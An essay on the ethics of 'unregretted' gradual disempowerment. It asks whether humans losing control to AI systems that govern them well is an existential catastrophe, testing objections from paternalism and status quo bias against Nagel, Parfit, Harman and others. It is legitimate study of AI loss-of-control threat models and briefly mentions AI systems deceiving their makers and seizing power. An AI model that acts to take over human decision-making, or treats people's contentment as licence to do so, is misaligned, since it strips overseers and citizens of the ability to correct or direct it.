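# Is a loss of human control that nobody regrets a catastrophe? The objections from paternalism and status quo bias

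## What is unregretted disempowerment, and why is it called a catastrophe?

Gradual disempowerment is a process in which people slowly lose influence over their economy, governments and culture to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, without any single moment of defeat. Disempowerment here means losing the ability to control resources or to influence the outcomes that shape their lives and society. Several writers on AI risk hold that such a loss, if it were permanent, would be an existential catastrophe, a class of events that includes human extinction.

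Unregretted disempowerment is a loss of human control in which people stay fed, housed and entertained, and get used to the arrangement. After a few generations, nearly all of them are content and do not want control back. In most other scenarios where humans lose control, people go hungry or live under a state that has no use for them. Whether unregretted disempowerment is a catastrophe depends more on values than on technology, and critics of the label point out that the people who would live in that world have no complaint.

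### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the process. It describes how humans could lose control without any AI system wanting power, and without the kind of abrupt event that discussions of AI risk have mostly focused on, such as an AI system deceiving its makers and then seizing power.

The argument starts from the observation that markets, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want. People secure some of this on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but on this account most of it comes about because the systems cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent for over a century, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other wage earners. A government that lives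 on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, and even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

AI could remove that need. Once AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Wages stop being households' main source of income. Tax revenue comes from AI profits, which puts a government in something like the position of an oil state. It can buy the loyalty of the few people it needs and has less reason to listen to the rest. Automated policing takes away the last resorts of refusal and revolt. People also cannot easily use one institution to rein in another. If the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, for example, households keep an income but depend for it on a state that no longer needs their work or their taxes.

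Kulveit and colleagues support this forecast with economic reasoning and historical comparison, because nobody has yet seen a society that didn't need its people. Even readers who doubt the forecast can ask how bad the outcome would be.

They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy and markets stop producing things that only humans use. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. Crime may fall and public services may improve. Citizens still vote and politicians still pass laws, but the politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law is. They compare the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous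 peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider reach than before while their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

Almost everyone would agree that absolute disempowerment is a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues judge the cultural and economic forms of relative disempowerment on different grounds. They write that the cultural form is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would no longer be able to steer away from harmful drift. They write that the economic form would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if quality of life never fell below today's level, because people would have lost the ability to direct resources to ends of their choosing. They therefore treat the loss of cultural control as bad because of what may follow from it, and the loss of economic control as bad even if nothing further goes wrong.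 Anyone who wants to call a contented, prosperous, powerless society a catastrophe in its own right needs the economic claim, which the paper makes in a single sentence with a citation.

### The example society

In one imagined case, a prosperous democracy leaves its budgets, its laws and most of its cultural production to AI systems over sixty years, without anyone planning it. In the first decade, ministers ask the systems for draft budgets and find them better than their own. By the third decade, parliament still votes on every budget but seldom amends one, because its amendments have a record of costing money. Legislators stop writing bills for much the same reason. Studios, newspapers and textbook publishers switch to AI because audiences prefer the results.

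By the sixtieth year, incomes are several times what they were. Elections take place on schedule with respectable turnout, but the government does the same things whichever party wins. When pollsters ask whether people should take these decisions back, almost nobody says yes, and many find the question odd.

In this case, nobody is hungry or afraid and no AI system has seized anything, so the usual grounds for complaint are absent. The case doesn't specify whether the people could still take back control if they tried, or how they came to be content.

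*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes a similar future, in which AI acts in people's best interests and people keep handing it decisions because deciding for themselves would bring worse results. Krook compares this to placing humanity under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for an adult who cannot. Krook still considers it an existential risk, on the grounds that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. But that is one of the argument's starting assumptions, and Krook defends it partly by denying that people without freedom can be truly happy. That defense questions whether the example society is possible, but gives someone who thinks it is possible no reason to call it a catastrophe.

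### Where it falls among existential catastrophes

Under the standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), an existential risk threatens either the early extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe occurs when that threat comes true. The people in the example society are alive, so their case can only fall under the second part of the definition.

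Of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, unregretted disempowerment most closely fits flawed realization, in which humanity comes near the highest feasible level of technology, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". This means that the future contains only a small part of the value it could have had, and that nobody can feasibly fix it afterwards. A future can be flawed in this way even if its inhabitants are happy or everyone agreed to it. One of Bostrom's examples has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient. He also imagines a reliable genie who grants humanity one wish for its future, and observes that even a unanimous humanity could choose a future that looked the most desirable of all but was dismally flawed.

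The definition could therefore cover the example society, but it doesn't establish that it does. Bostrom acknowledges that identifying flawed realization, unlike extinction, requires a value judgement. We could not tell from incomes, laws or surveys that the example society has achieved only a small fraction of what it might have unless we first decided what would have been worth achieving. Bostrom also uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, whatever its species. Control could then pass from people to machines with no loss of potential, provided the machines mattered morally and used that control well. A claim about the disempowerment of *humans* therefore needs a further premise. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) states one separately, as the last step of its argument, that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans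 would be an existential catastrophe. Even this premise fits the example society awkwardly, because its people chose every step but nobody chose the overall result.

Toby Ord, also a philosopher, comes nearer to the case. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, explains the loss of potential as getting stuck with a bad set of futures. One form it can take is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but in a terrible form that it cannot leave. He sorts such dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, and the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has a reference page that illustrates each kind:

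- In an undesired dystopia nobody wants the world they live in, but nobody can change it alone. The blogger Scott Alexander's toy example is a society whose members must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must unite to kill anyone who breaks the rules.
- In an enforced dystopia some people want the arrangement and the rest have to live under it, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
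- In a desired dystopia most of the people living in it want it.

If unregretted disempowerment is a dystopia at all, it is an unusual example of a desired one. Convergence Analysis' explanatory essay *clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes the examples that Ord finds plausible: a world that forever fails to notice some key form of injustice, a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion, and a world whose people replace themselves with machines that turn out to be incapable of feeling. An outsider can point to a mistake in each, since somebody suffers unnoticed in the first, a creed can never be corrected in the second, and nobody is left to enjoy anything in the third. The example society, as described, has no hidden victims, and its people can feel. If anything is wrong with it, it is that its people do not run it, which makes it a harder test of the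 category of desired dystopias than the cases the category was made for.

A society with high incomes and satisfied citizens does not look "terrible", and Ord concedes that it may seem strange to call a future catastrophic merely for falling far short of the best. He replies with an analogy, which Convergence Analysis also quotes, about parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the parents may have locked in a catastrophic outcome for its later life. By the same reasoning, Ord would count a permanent halt at today's level of civilization as an existential catastrophe if far better levels were within reach.

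The analogy shows that a loss can consist entirely in what never happens, but it works well because most people roughly agree on what schooling would have given the child. They agree much less on what self-government would have given a society whose AI systems govern it better than its own politicians did. The answer depends on one's moral theory, as the EA Forum page acknowledges. On classical utilitarianism, which counts only total happiness, a world that permanently gave everybody the life of today's most privileged citizens might still be a dystopia, because so much more happiness was possible. But a classical utilitarian has no objection to rule by AI as such. If the systems in the example society turned resources into happiness more efficiently than people would have done, the handover was an improvement. It was a catastrophe only if we also assume that the systems use the resources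 for something worthless, or if we adopt a theory that gives weight to people running their own affairs.

Definitions also differ over what has to be lost. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys several options, including a loss of potential and a loss of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. The choice matters more here than it does for extinction. Suppose the people of the example society could take back control of their budgets and laws at any time, but never will because they do not want to. Their potential is then arguably intact, but the expected value of their future may have collapsed, since any better futures that depended on their taking charge will not happen. Under the expected-value definition, contentment can rule out those futures about as effectively as force.

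The more recent *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permanent human disempowerment as a separate endpoint, beside irreversible collapse and extinction, because deaths alone cannot measure how severe an existential outcome is. Listing it separately is sensible, but doesn't explain why a disempowered population that is doing well should be on the list.

### Satisfied and not in control

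The people in the example society get what they want but do not seem to be in control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which allows for this combination. For humanity as a whole, which has no central authority, control is the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future that people inhabit. The researchers expect that if humanity loses this capacity, the loss will come largely from an accumulation of local acts of delegation, many of them rational.

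That definition closely matches the sixty years of the example society, and the part about resetting separates satisfaction from control. The society's people have goals and see most of them met. But if they came to want a different kind of country, that would change nothing, because their votes no longer affect what happens. On this definition they have lost control, however they feel about it. Whether they have lost anything of value is a separate question, and Chin and colleagues do not treat every loss of control, such as a person missing a train or a government losing an election, as a disaster.

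Kulveit and colleagues use a different standard. They define alignment, for whole societies as well as single AI systems, as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, so disempowerment is the end point of growing misalignment. This definition makes their own conclusion harder to defend, because it treats a gap between what people want and what they get as closed whether the outcomes change or the wants do.

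Invented figures for a hundred citizens of the example society show the effect. The measure is the number of people who want a say in government and do not have one. At the start, ninety want a say and all ninety have it, so the count is zero. After thirty years, votes have almost stopped mattering and sixty people still want a say, so the count is sixty. After sixty years, votes do not matter at all and only three people still want a say, so the count is three. By this measure, the society fell out of alignment and then came most of the way back, although nobody regained any power. An observer who arrived in the sixtieth year and used only this measure would conclude that the society was well aligned.

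Kulveit and colleagues could answer that their definition can be read as describing a mechanism without assuming a theory of the good, since they say explicitly that they are not arguing about whether present systems are ethical or just. They also note that culture shapes what people want, but maintain that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare, which gives them a second standard besides wants. Yet the example society also does well by any ordinary measure of welfare. The judgement that its disempowerment is a catastrophe therefore rests entirely on the sentence about lost potential, and Bostrom and Ord both leave the meaning of "potential" to be settled by a theory of value.

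One response is to deny that satisfying people's wants is enough. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* argues this about a future so abundant that everyone gets most of what they want. *no easy eutopia* adds that past societies kept up rigid social ranks and shut many people out of political life, and that often the wrong was not obvious even to the people who suffered it. This suggests that the absence of complaint proves little. But it also means that someone other than the contented people has to judge their situation, which gives rise to the objections.

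The objection from paternalism is that calling contented adults victims of a catastrophe, and acting on that view, overrules their judgement about their own good. The objection from imposed values is that the high value placed on self-government is a conviction of particular people at a particular time, and later generations have no duty to share it. The objection from status quo bias is that people today would call the example society a catastrophe mainly because humans happen to be in charge now, and that they could not justify their preference for human control if they had to argue for it from scratch.

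## Can a loss be bad if nobody regrets it?

All three objections depend on the inference that if nobody in the example society regrets the loss of control, nothing bad has happened. On a strong reading, regret is part of what makes a loss bad, so a loss that nobody regrets isn't bad. On a weaker reading, the lack of regret is only evidence that the loss was harmless. Someone who rejects the strong reading may still have to take that evidence seriously.

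The strong reading is close to the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. In *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel points out that, on this view, a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back would suffer no misfortune as long as he never found out. Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal upsets people because being betrayed is bad, not the other way around. But the betrayed man would mind if he knew, whereas the people of the example society know that AI systems write their budgets and laws and still don't mind. Whether they are worse off therefore depends on what makes a life go well.

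### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort theories of what makes a life good for the person living it into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, and by that measure the handover improved people's lives. Some people were frustrated in the middle decades, when votes had almost stopped mattering and many still wanted a say, but later generations do not feel that frustration. John Stuart Mill added that some pleasures are better in kind, and that we can tell which by asking people who have experienced both. A follower of Mill might say that self-government is one of the higher pleasures. By the sixtieth year, though, hardly anyone who has experienced it is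 left to ask, since a citizen who was twenty at the start is now eighty.

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Many philosophers prefer these theories to hedonism because wanting to do something is different from wanting the experience of doing it. The example society again does well if only present desires count, but it may not if past desires count too.

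Suppose a woman is twenty-five when the handover begins and wants a real say in how her country is run for the rest of her life. By fifty she has lost interest. When she is fifty-five, votes have almost stopped mattering, and she never minds. She never lacks a say while she wants one. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* treats such mismatches in timing as a general puzzle for desire theories, which must explain whether, and when, a person benefits if she gets what she wanted only after she has stopped wanting it.

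One answer is that satisfying a desire someone no longer has does not benefit them, so the woman in the example has lost nothing. *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* defends the opposite view, that it benefits them at the past time when they had the desire. By the same reasoning, the decline of voting made the woman's life at thirty go worse. Whether she got what she wanted at thirty depended partly on what happened later, and this does not require causes to work backwards.

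The University of Oxford talk *Past Desires and Well-Being* distinguishes conditional desires, which we want satisfied only if we still have them, from unconditional ones, which we want satisfied even if we don't. Someone who wants fish for dinner tomorrow usually wants it only if they still feel like fish then, whereas someone who wants to stay sober tomorrow wants it even if they will have changed their mind. The speaker argues that desire theorists should not count past desires of either kind, while the philosopher H. E. Baber counts the unconditional ones. A desire for self-government could be of either kind. If the woman wanted a vote only to get better schools, her desire lapsed once the schools were good. If at thirty she would have been appalled at the thought of not caring about her vote, then on Baber's view her later contentment does not cancel the loss. But this lets her younger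 self overrule her older one, and it isn't obvious why it should.

None of this covers people born in the fiftieth year, who never wanted a say. A desire theorist might ask instead what they would want if they were fully informed. The Stanford entry illustrates the idea with an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or gardener and chooses to stay, but he has no conception of those other lives, and one of them might have suited him better. Like him, the later generations have known only one arrangement. But the entry adds that on a desire theory people benefit only from getting what they actually want. If the later generations would want self-government once informed, but do not want it now, giving it to them now would not benefit them.

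*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* goes further in favor of the contented. It argues that how good a life is for people depends on how they feel about it while leading it, not on how they would have felt had they never led it. The horror that people today feel at the example society would then have no bearing on how good life there is for its citizens. But the paper also rejects the idea that a person's preference between two lives determines which is better for that person. The citizens' preference for their own lives over self-governing ones therefore doesn't settle which are better, since people who governed themselves might have liked their lives even more.

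Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better even if the person living it neither enjoys nor wants them. This is the only one of the three theories on which the example society's later generations could clearly be worse off, and then only if the list includes something they have lost. Some theorists include autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. But the people of the example society may have plenty of autonomy, since the example doesn't rule out their choosing their own work, friends and beliefs. They have lost a share in decisions made for everyone. In a large democracy each person's share was already tiny, because one vote among millions almost never changes who governs. So it is hard to show that any single citizen has lost much, even though together they have lost nearly all their influence over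 the state.

Critics call such theories elitist for counting things as good for people who don't want them. One response is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit people only if they enjoy or want them. This answers the critics, but it also implies that losing self-government doesn't harm the later generations, who feel no attraction to it. A looser condition requires only that people would favor the good if they were rational and informed. The polls in the example society can't show whether its citizens would favor self-government under those conditions.

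### Nagel's contented adult

Nagel's essay also describes a case in which the victim does not mind his loss. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, and he is free from care. Most people would call this terrible, above all for the man himself. Nagel considers the objection that nobody pitied the man when he was in the same condition at three months old, and that the adult who might deserve pity has disappeared. He answers that an adult reduced to this state is unfortunate even though a contented infant is not. If we consider the person he was and the person he could be now, Nagel writes, what happened to him is a "perfectly intelligible catastrophe".

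Nagel argues that good and bad fortune mostly depend on a person's history and possibilities, so we often can't tell how someone has fared from their state at one moment. A consistent hedonist can disagree, but must then say that the injury did the man no harm if his infant pleasures are as great as his adult ones were. Few people will accept that, and anyone who rejects it has given up the strong reading of the inference. An opinion poll in the sixtieth year measures only people's state at that moment.

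Unlike the injured man, the people of the example society keep their minds, even if AI systems act as their custodian. They can read the history of their parliament, argue about it and understand what their grandparents gave up. The man's silence is no evidence either way about whether his new life is good, because the injury destroyed his ability to judge it. The citizens can judge theirs, and if they are content with it, anyone who calls their loss bad has to answer that opinion. They also lost only one kind of activity, which many people in existing democracies barely take part in, whereas the man lost almost everything that an adult can do.

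The comparison is even weaker for people born after the change. They never had the control that was lost, and Nagel says that if there is a loss, someone must suffer it. He writes that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for humans if we were all naturally blind. A citizen born in the seventieth year might likewise say that living without political power is no misfortune.

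But Nagel doesn't think a condition is harmless just because it is normal. If everyone were bound to spend their last six months in agony, the agony would be just as bad. A person can also be deprived of something they never had. Ord's uneducated child never had any schooling to lose but could have had it, whereas the mole could never have seen. Whether the later generations are more like the child or the mole depends on whether those same people could have lived in a society that governed itself.

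### Why later gladness proves little

Even if regret isn't what makes a loss bad, its absence might be good evidence that no harm was done. People often reason this way about their own choices. Someone deciding between working on a paper and going to a film may predict that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and conclude that she should. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks why this looks sensible when very similar arguments do not. A fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby can predict that she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, but it doesn't follow that she should have the baby now.

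Harman traces the mistake to the plausible-sounding principle that you should already prefer something if you expect to reasonably prefer it later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse at judging. A parallel principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs are always meant to be true and the truth doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because who we love changes. Once the child exists, the mother can reasonably prefer that it exists because she loves it, even while admitting that her life would have gone better if she had waited. She doesn't have that reason before she conceives, because there is no child to love.

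Harman's other main case involves parents who can choose a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. If they refuse it, they will probably raise a happy deaf adult whom they love as he is, and all of them will be glad of the refusal. Harman thinks the parents should choose the implant anyway, on the grounds that deafness closes off important possibilities. Many deaf people dispute this, and Harman acknowledges that it is controversial. But the argument against the principle requires only that the parents are not obliged to prefer leaving the baby deaf.

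The fourteen-year-old would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the child she had later. Asking which choice would make her *more* glad does not show which is better. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She would still be very glad if she had the child, and only mildly glad if she decided against it.

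A citizen in the sixtieth year of the example society is in a similar position. Her marriage, her career and her children all came about in a country that AI systems ran, and she can't wish that history away without wishing them away too. If people had kept control, the citizens of that country would have had equally good reasons to be glad of their own history. We should therefore expect very little regret whichever history was better.

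In *Précis of The View from Here*, a summary of his book on regret, R. Jay Wallace (2016) defines regret in its purest form as a preference that something in the past had been otherwise, and affirmation as a preference that it had not. He argues that a person who affirms someone they love is committed to affirming whatever was historically necessary for that person to exist, which he calls the affirmation dynamic. The young mother cannot regret her decision to conceive, but her inability to regret it doesn't justify it after the fact. Wallace concludes that, for all we know, our attachments commit us to affirming past atrocities without which the people we love would never have been born. If people can end up affirming an atrocity in this way, their affirming a handover of control is poor evidence that it was a good idea.

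Other philosophers doubt that affirmation reaches so far. Alan Thomas, reviewing *The View from Here* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is surprised at how little the book defends the affirmation dynamic. Nagel, reviewing it in the London Review of Books, suggests a sort of statute of limitations, under which we can take the distant past as given and need neither affirm nor regret it. If someone can love her life without having to affirm everything that led to it, the citizens could have regretted the handover but didn't, which makes their lack of regret harder to explain away.

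Attachment also explains only people's attitude to the past. The pollsters in the example society asked about the future, namely whether people should take decisions back. Taking back control of the budget next year would not undo anyone's marriage or erase anyone's children. A citizen could be glad of everything that led to her life and still want to vote in elections that count. Something else must explain why almost nobody wants this. The AI systems may govern better, or people may have stopped wanting what they had no chance of getting, which philosophers call an adaptive preference.

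### When a lack of regret is evidence

Harman still treats future gladness as a reason to think a choice was right, since people who are glad of a choice are usually glad because things went better. But other facts can defeat this reason, and Harman gives a partial list. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

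The last two clearly apply to how the citizens feel about the past. Nothing in the description suggests that their contentment is unreasonable. Misleading evidence is harder to rule out, since AI systems produce the newspapers and textbooks from which people would learn how well they are governed. These may be accurate, but readers have few independent ways to check them.

Some people's lack of regret would count for much more than others'. It would count most from people who had lived under both arrangements, were well informed about both, and could complain and act on their complaint without much difficulty or risk. If such people looked back after twenty years and did not want control returned, a critic who still called the handover a catastrophe would owe them a serious explanation. It would be odd to dismiss their opinion yet trust that of people today, who have experienced only one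 of the two arrangements.

In the example society, the best available witnesses are the people who were adults at the start, but almost all of them are dead by the sixtieth year. The number of people who want a say could therefore have fallen from ninety in a hundred to three without anyone changing their mind. "Nobody regrets it" would then be true mainly because the people who regretted it had died. To use the lack of regret as evidence, we would need to follow the same people over time and ask what changed their views.

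### Who has lost something?

The case for calling the change a loss is strongest for the people who lived through it. They had a share in governing their country, many of them wanted to keep it, and it became worthless during their lifetimes. They are worse off on an objective list that includes self-government, and on any desire theory for as long as they still want a say. Wallace's discussion of an artist who abandoned his family to paint supports their complaint. According to Nagel's review, Wallace thinks the artist cannot simply affirm his choice, however well it turned out, because the family he wronged still exists and still has a claim on him. In the thirtieth year of the example society, the 60 percent of citizens who still want a say have a claim of this kind.

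But these people make up only two or three generations. A loss to them might be a serious injustice, but to call it an *existential* catastrophe, we have to count the much longer future and ask whether anyone born later is worse off than they would have been.

Derek Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, gives a case that shows why this is difficult. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that kills it at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different, healthy child who lives to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But her impatience would not make the first child worse off, because that child would never have existed if she had waited. Large policies also affect who is born. A choice about energy or budgets alters people's lives in small ways, including whom they meet and when they conceive, until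 after a few generations entirely different people exist.

This is the non-identity problem, and it applies fully to the example society. Keeping control of budgets and laws would not have made the citizens of the hundredth year freer, because they would never have been born. As long as their lives are worth living, the original handover was not worse for them. Anyone who believes that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody must therefore conclude that nothing has gone wrong for these later generations. The philosopher David Boonin accepts a similar conclusion about acts. He holds that an act that is worse for no one cannot be wrong, although he agrees that the outcome may be worse.

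The problem covers only choices made before a person's conception. Suppose a woman is born fifty years after the handover, and the country could still take back control when she is thirty. That decision can make her life better or worse, because she already exists. Each generation can therefore lose something when a revocable handover is not reversed, provided that self-government is good for them. But nobody born after an irrevocable handover could ever have lived in a self-governing society, so the more permanent the loss is, the harder it is to find a later person who has suffered it.

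Some philosophers reply that an act can wrong people without making them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who conceive a child under a contract to sell it into slavery. The child would not otherwise have existed and has a life worth living, but the couple seem to have violated its rights. If people have a right to a share in governing themselves, the handover might wrong later generations in the same way. Parfit objects that someone who doesn't regret how they came to exist may in effect have waived the right. David Velleman answers that being glad to be born does not waive one's birthright. In the example society, a waiver would be more convincing if people could exercise the right whenever they chose, but even then one generation could hardly waive it for the next.

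Parfit thought it makes no moral difference whether the people in a worse future are the same people who would have lived in the better one. According to his early, impersonal principle Q, if the same number of people would exist either way, the outcome in which they have a lower quality of life is worse. He later called the appeal to impersonal principles a mistake and preferred to say that one outcome can benefit people more than another even if the people are different. Either view lets us compare the example society with a self-governing one without finding an individual victim.

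Neither version settles which society is better. Suppose we could score how well lives go, and that comfort and enjoyment are worth 80 points to each person in the example society and 70 in a poorer society that governs itself. If only these count and the populations are equal, the example society is the better outcome under principle Q. If governing themselves is worth a further 15 points to each person, the self-governing society is better, with 85 points per person against 80. The impersonal reply therefore removes the need for a victim, but it doesn't resolve the dispute between the three theories of well-being.

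Another argument avoids that dispute. Larry Temkin, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that the value of an outcome depends on ideals such as fairness and human flourishing as well as on the amount of well-being. Someone who counts collective self-government among those ideals can say that losing it permanently makes the world worse even if every life goes as well as before. People who think only well-being ultimately matters will reject this, and those who accept it still have to say how much comfort people should give up for self-government.

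## Is it paternalistic to judge contented people badly off?

Someone who thinks that self-government makes a life go better will conclude that the citizens of the example society are badly off, though nearly all of them would disagree. According to the objection from paternalism, an outsider who sticks to this conclusion treats competent adults like children who don't know what is good for them. Whether the charge is fair depends partly on whether a judgment about other people can be paternalistic, or only an action toward them.

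### Judging and interfering

Jessica Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, takes the standard definition from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin breaks the idea down into three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another if:

- the act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy
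- the first person does it without the other's consent
- the first person does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety meets all three conditions. Now suppose someone reads a description of the example society, concludes that its citizens have suffered a catastrophe, and does nothing about it.

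Dworkin finds the first condition, interference, the hardest to pin down. Clear cases include threatening people, lying to them and withholding information they have a right to. In a less clear case, a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. But even this father changes what his child can get, whereas the reader of the description leaves the citizens' laws, incomes and options as they were. Telling the citizens the reader's verdict would probably not count as interference either, since Dworkin denies that a warning label on a cigarette pack interferes with a smoker's liberty or autonomy.

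The reader does meet the second condition, because the citizens have not consented to the verdict. Dworkin's condition also covers people who neither consent nor refuse, for instance because they don't know what someone is doing to them. But we rarely have people's consent for our opinions of them, good or bad, so meeting this condition means little unless the reader also meets the first.

The third condition also fails. People usually accept a verdict because they think it is true, not to do anyone good. Some, such as those who follow Temkin, may not be thinking of the citizens' good at all and may object only to the loss of an ideal. Dworkin separates paternalism from legal moralism, the idea that the state may ban some acts simply because they are wrong. Dworkin's example is a ban on "dwarf tossing", a barroom contest in which the dwarfs agree to take part and receive pay and protective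 gear. Someone who condemned the example society on Temkin's grounds would be closer to a moralist than to a paternalist.

On Dworkin's account, merely judging contented people to be badly off is not paternalism. Deciding that something is bad is separate from deciding to prevent it, even if, as critics may reply, a term like "existential catastrophe" is reserved for events that people should go to great lengths to prevent. A doctor can think that a patient's refusal of treatment is a disaster and still respect it. A law that stopped people from handing decisions to AI systems would interfere with them, and would need its own justification.

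### The low opinion behind the verdict

Cholbi (2016) observes that the standard definition leaves open which of a person's capacities a paternalist interferes with. Some philosophers think it is the person's judgment, and that someone can be a paternalist without restricting anyone's liberty. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, gives an example. Angus is trying to give up smoking. His brother Malcolm expects him to fail, so every morning he buys up Angus's favorite brand from the local shops. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights and may even make him freer, since Angus wants to quit. But he treats Angus like a child by working around him instead of talking to him.

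Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism, which Fox quotes, covers such cases. For Shiffrin, paternalists substitute their own judgement or agency for someone else's because they regard their own as superior, on a matter that concerns the other person's interests or is legitimately the other person's to control. They need not be trying to help. If a philosopher at a conference interrupts a colleague who is mangling an important question and asks it properly herself, she acts paternalistically even if she only wants to hear the answer.

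Jonathan Quong finds this too broad. On his definition, paternalists try to improve another person's welfare, interests or values because they judge that person less than able to do it, even with the relevant information. Shiffrin thinks paternalism conveys a special insult to autonomous people. Quong thinks it diminishes adults' moral status by treating them as if they couldn't rationally pursue their own good.

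Both definitions describe behavior, so someone who merely thinks the citizens are badly off is not a paternalist. But the critic can object to that judgment without calling it paternalistic. If paternalistic acts are wrong because of the low opinion behind them, and the judgment about the example society rests on the same low opinion, then the judgment is objectionable even if nobody acts on it.

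Calling contented citizens badly off can imply a low opinion of them, and how low depends on what mistake they are supposed to be making. Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground is wrong about a fact, but if he jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important, any mistake he makes is about values. If AI-written newspapers have misled the citizens about how well they are governed, an outsider can call them badly off without doubting their judgement. If the newspapers are accurate, the outsider has to hold that well-informed adults have misjudged the value of governing themselves, which places the outsider's judgement above theirs.

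Even so, the claim is milder than Quong's wording suggests. Turner (2024) points out in *Paternalism at a Distance* that people can have an ability and still make mistakes in using it. Everyone misjudges their own good sometimes, and we can say so without treating anyone as less than an adult.

David Enoch, whose argument both Turner and Fox discuss, denies that people have any moral claim on others to think well of them, since beliefs should follow the evidence. Fox explains this by distinguishing recognition respect, which we owe everyone simply because they are moral agents, from appraisal respect, which depends on how good someone is at something. A person who won't admit that Serena Williams is a great tennis player is mistaken but does her no moral wrong. An outsider who underrates the citizens' judgement is likewise mistaken about them, but the mistake doesn't deny them anything they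 have a right to.

This defense covers only opinions that the evidence supports, and the outsider has very little evidence about how well the citizens judge, beyond the fact that they and the outsider disagree about self-government. It would be circular to infer from this disagreement that the citizens' judgement is poor and then dismiss the disagreement for that reason. The outsider needs an independent reason to doubt their judgement, such as a fact about how they came to be content.

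### Can anyone insult people who are not yet born?

Turner thinks Quong has confused moral status with social status. Moral status doesn't vary with ability, so nobody can lower it by thinking poorly of someone's judgement. Social status depends on how others regard us, and the state can lower it by singling out a group as unable to look after itself. Turner also argues that the thought "I run my life better than you run yours" matters only between people who could be social peers. We have no reason to compare our willpower with the state's, because the state doesn't face temptations such as sugary drinks.

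By that reasoning, today's low opinions can do little harm to people in the distant future. The adults who begin the handover will never meet the citizens of the hundredth year or compete with them for standing. The judgment could do more harm to people who are alive when it is made. If citizens in the thirtieth year who still want a say describe the rest as victims who can't see what they have lost, they are looking down on their own neighbors and may find it easier to ignore them.

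Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, gives the critic a way to extend the charge of insult to later generations. For Cornell, an action is paternalistic if it provides some benefit and implies that the person acting knows better than the recipient what will benefit them, whatever the intention behind it. A park ranger who bans climbing on some rocks to protect rare lichens may insult rock climbers without having thought about them. On this account, advice can also be paternalistic, as when someone politely tells everyone in line at a McDonald's about the nutritional content of their food, but yelling "I know better than you" is not, because it doesn't look like help.

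Suppose a group in the example society's first decade writes a letter for citizens to open in the sixtieth year. The letter tells them that they are victims of a catastrophe and explains how to restore parliament's powers. It isn't paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, because it takes no options away. It could be on Cornell's, because the writers offer help and imply that they know better than their readers.

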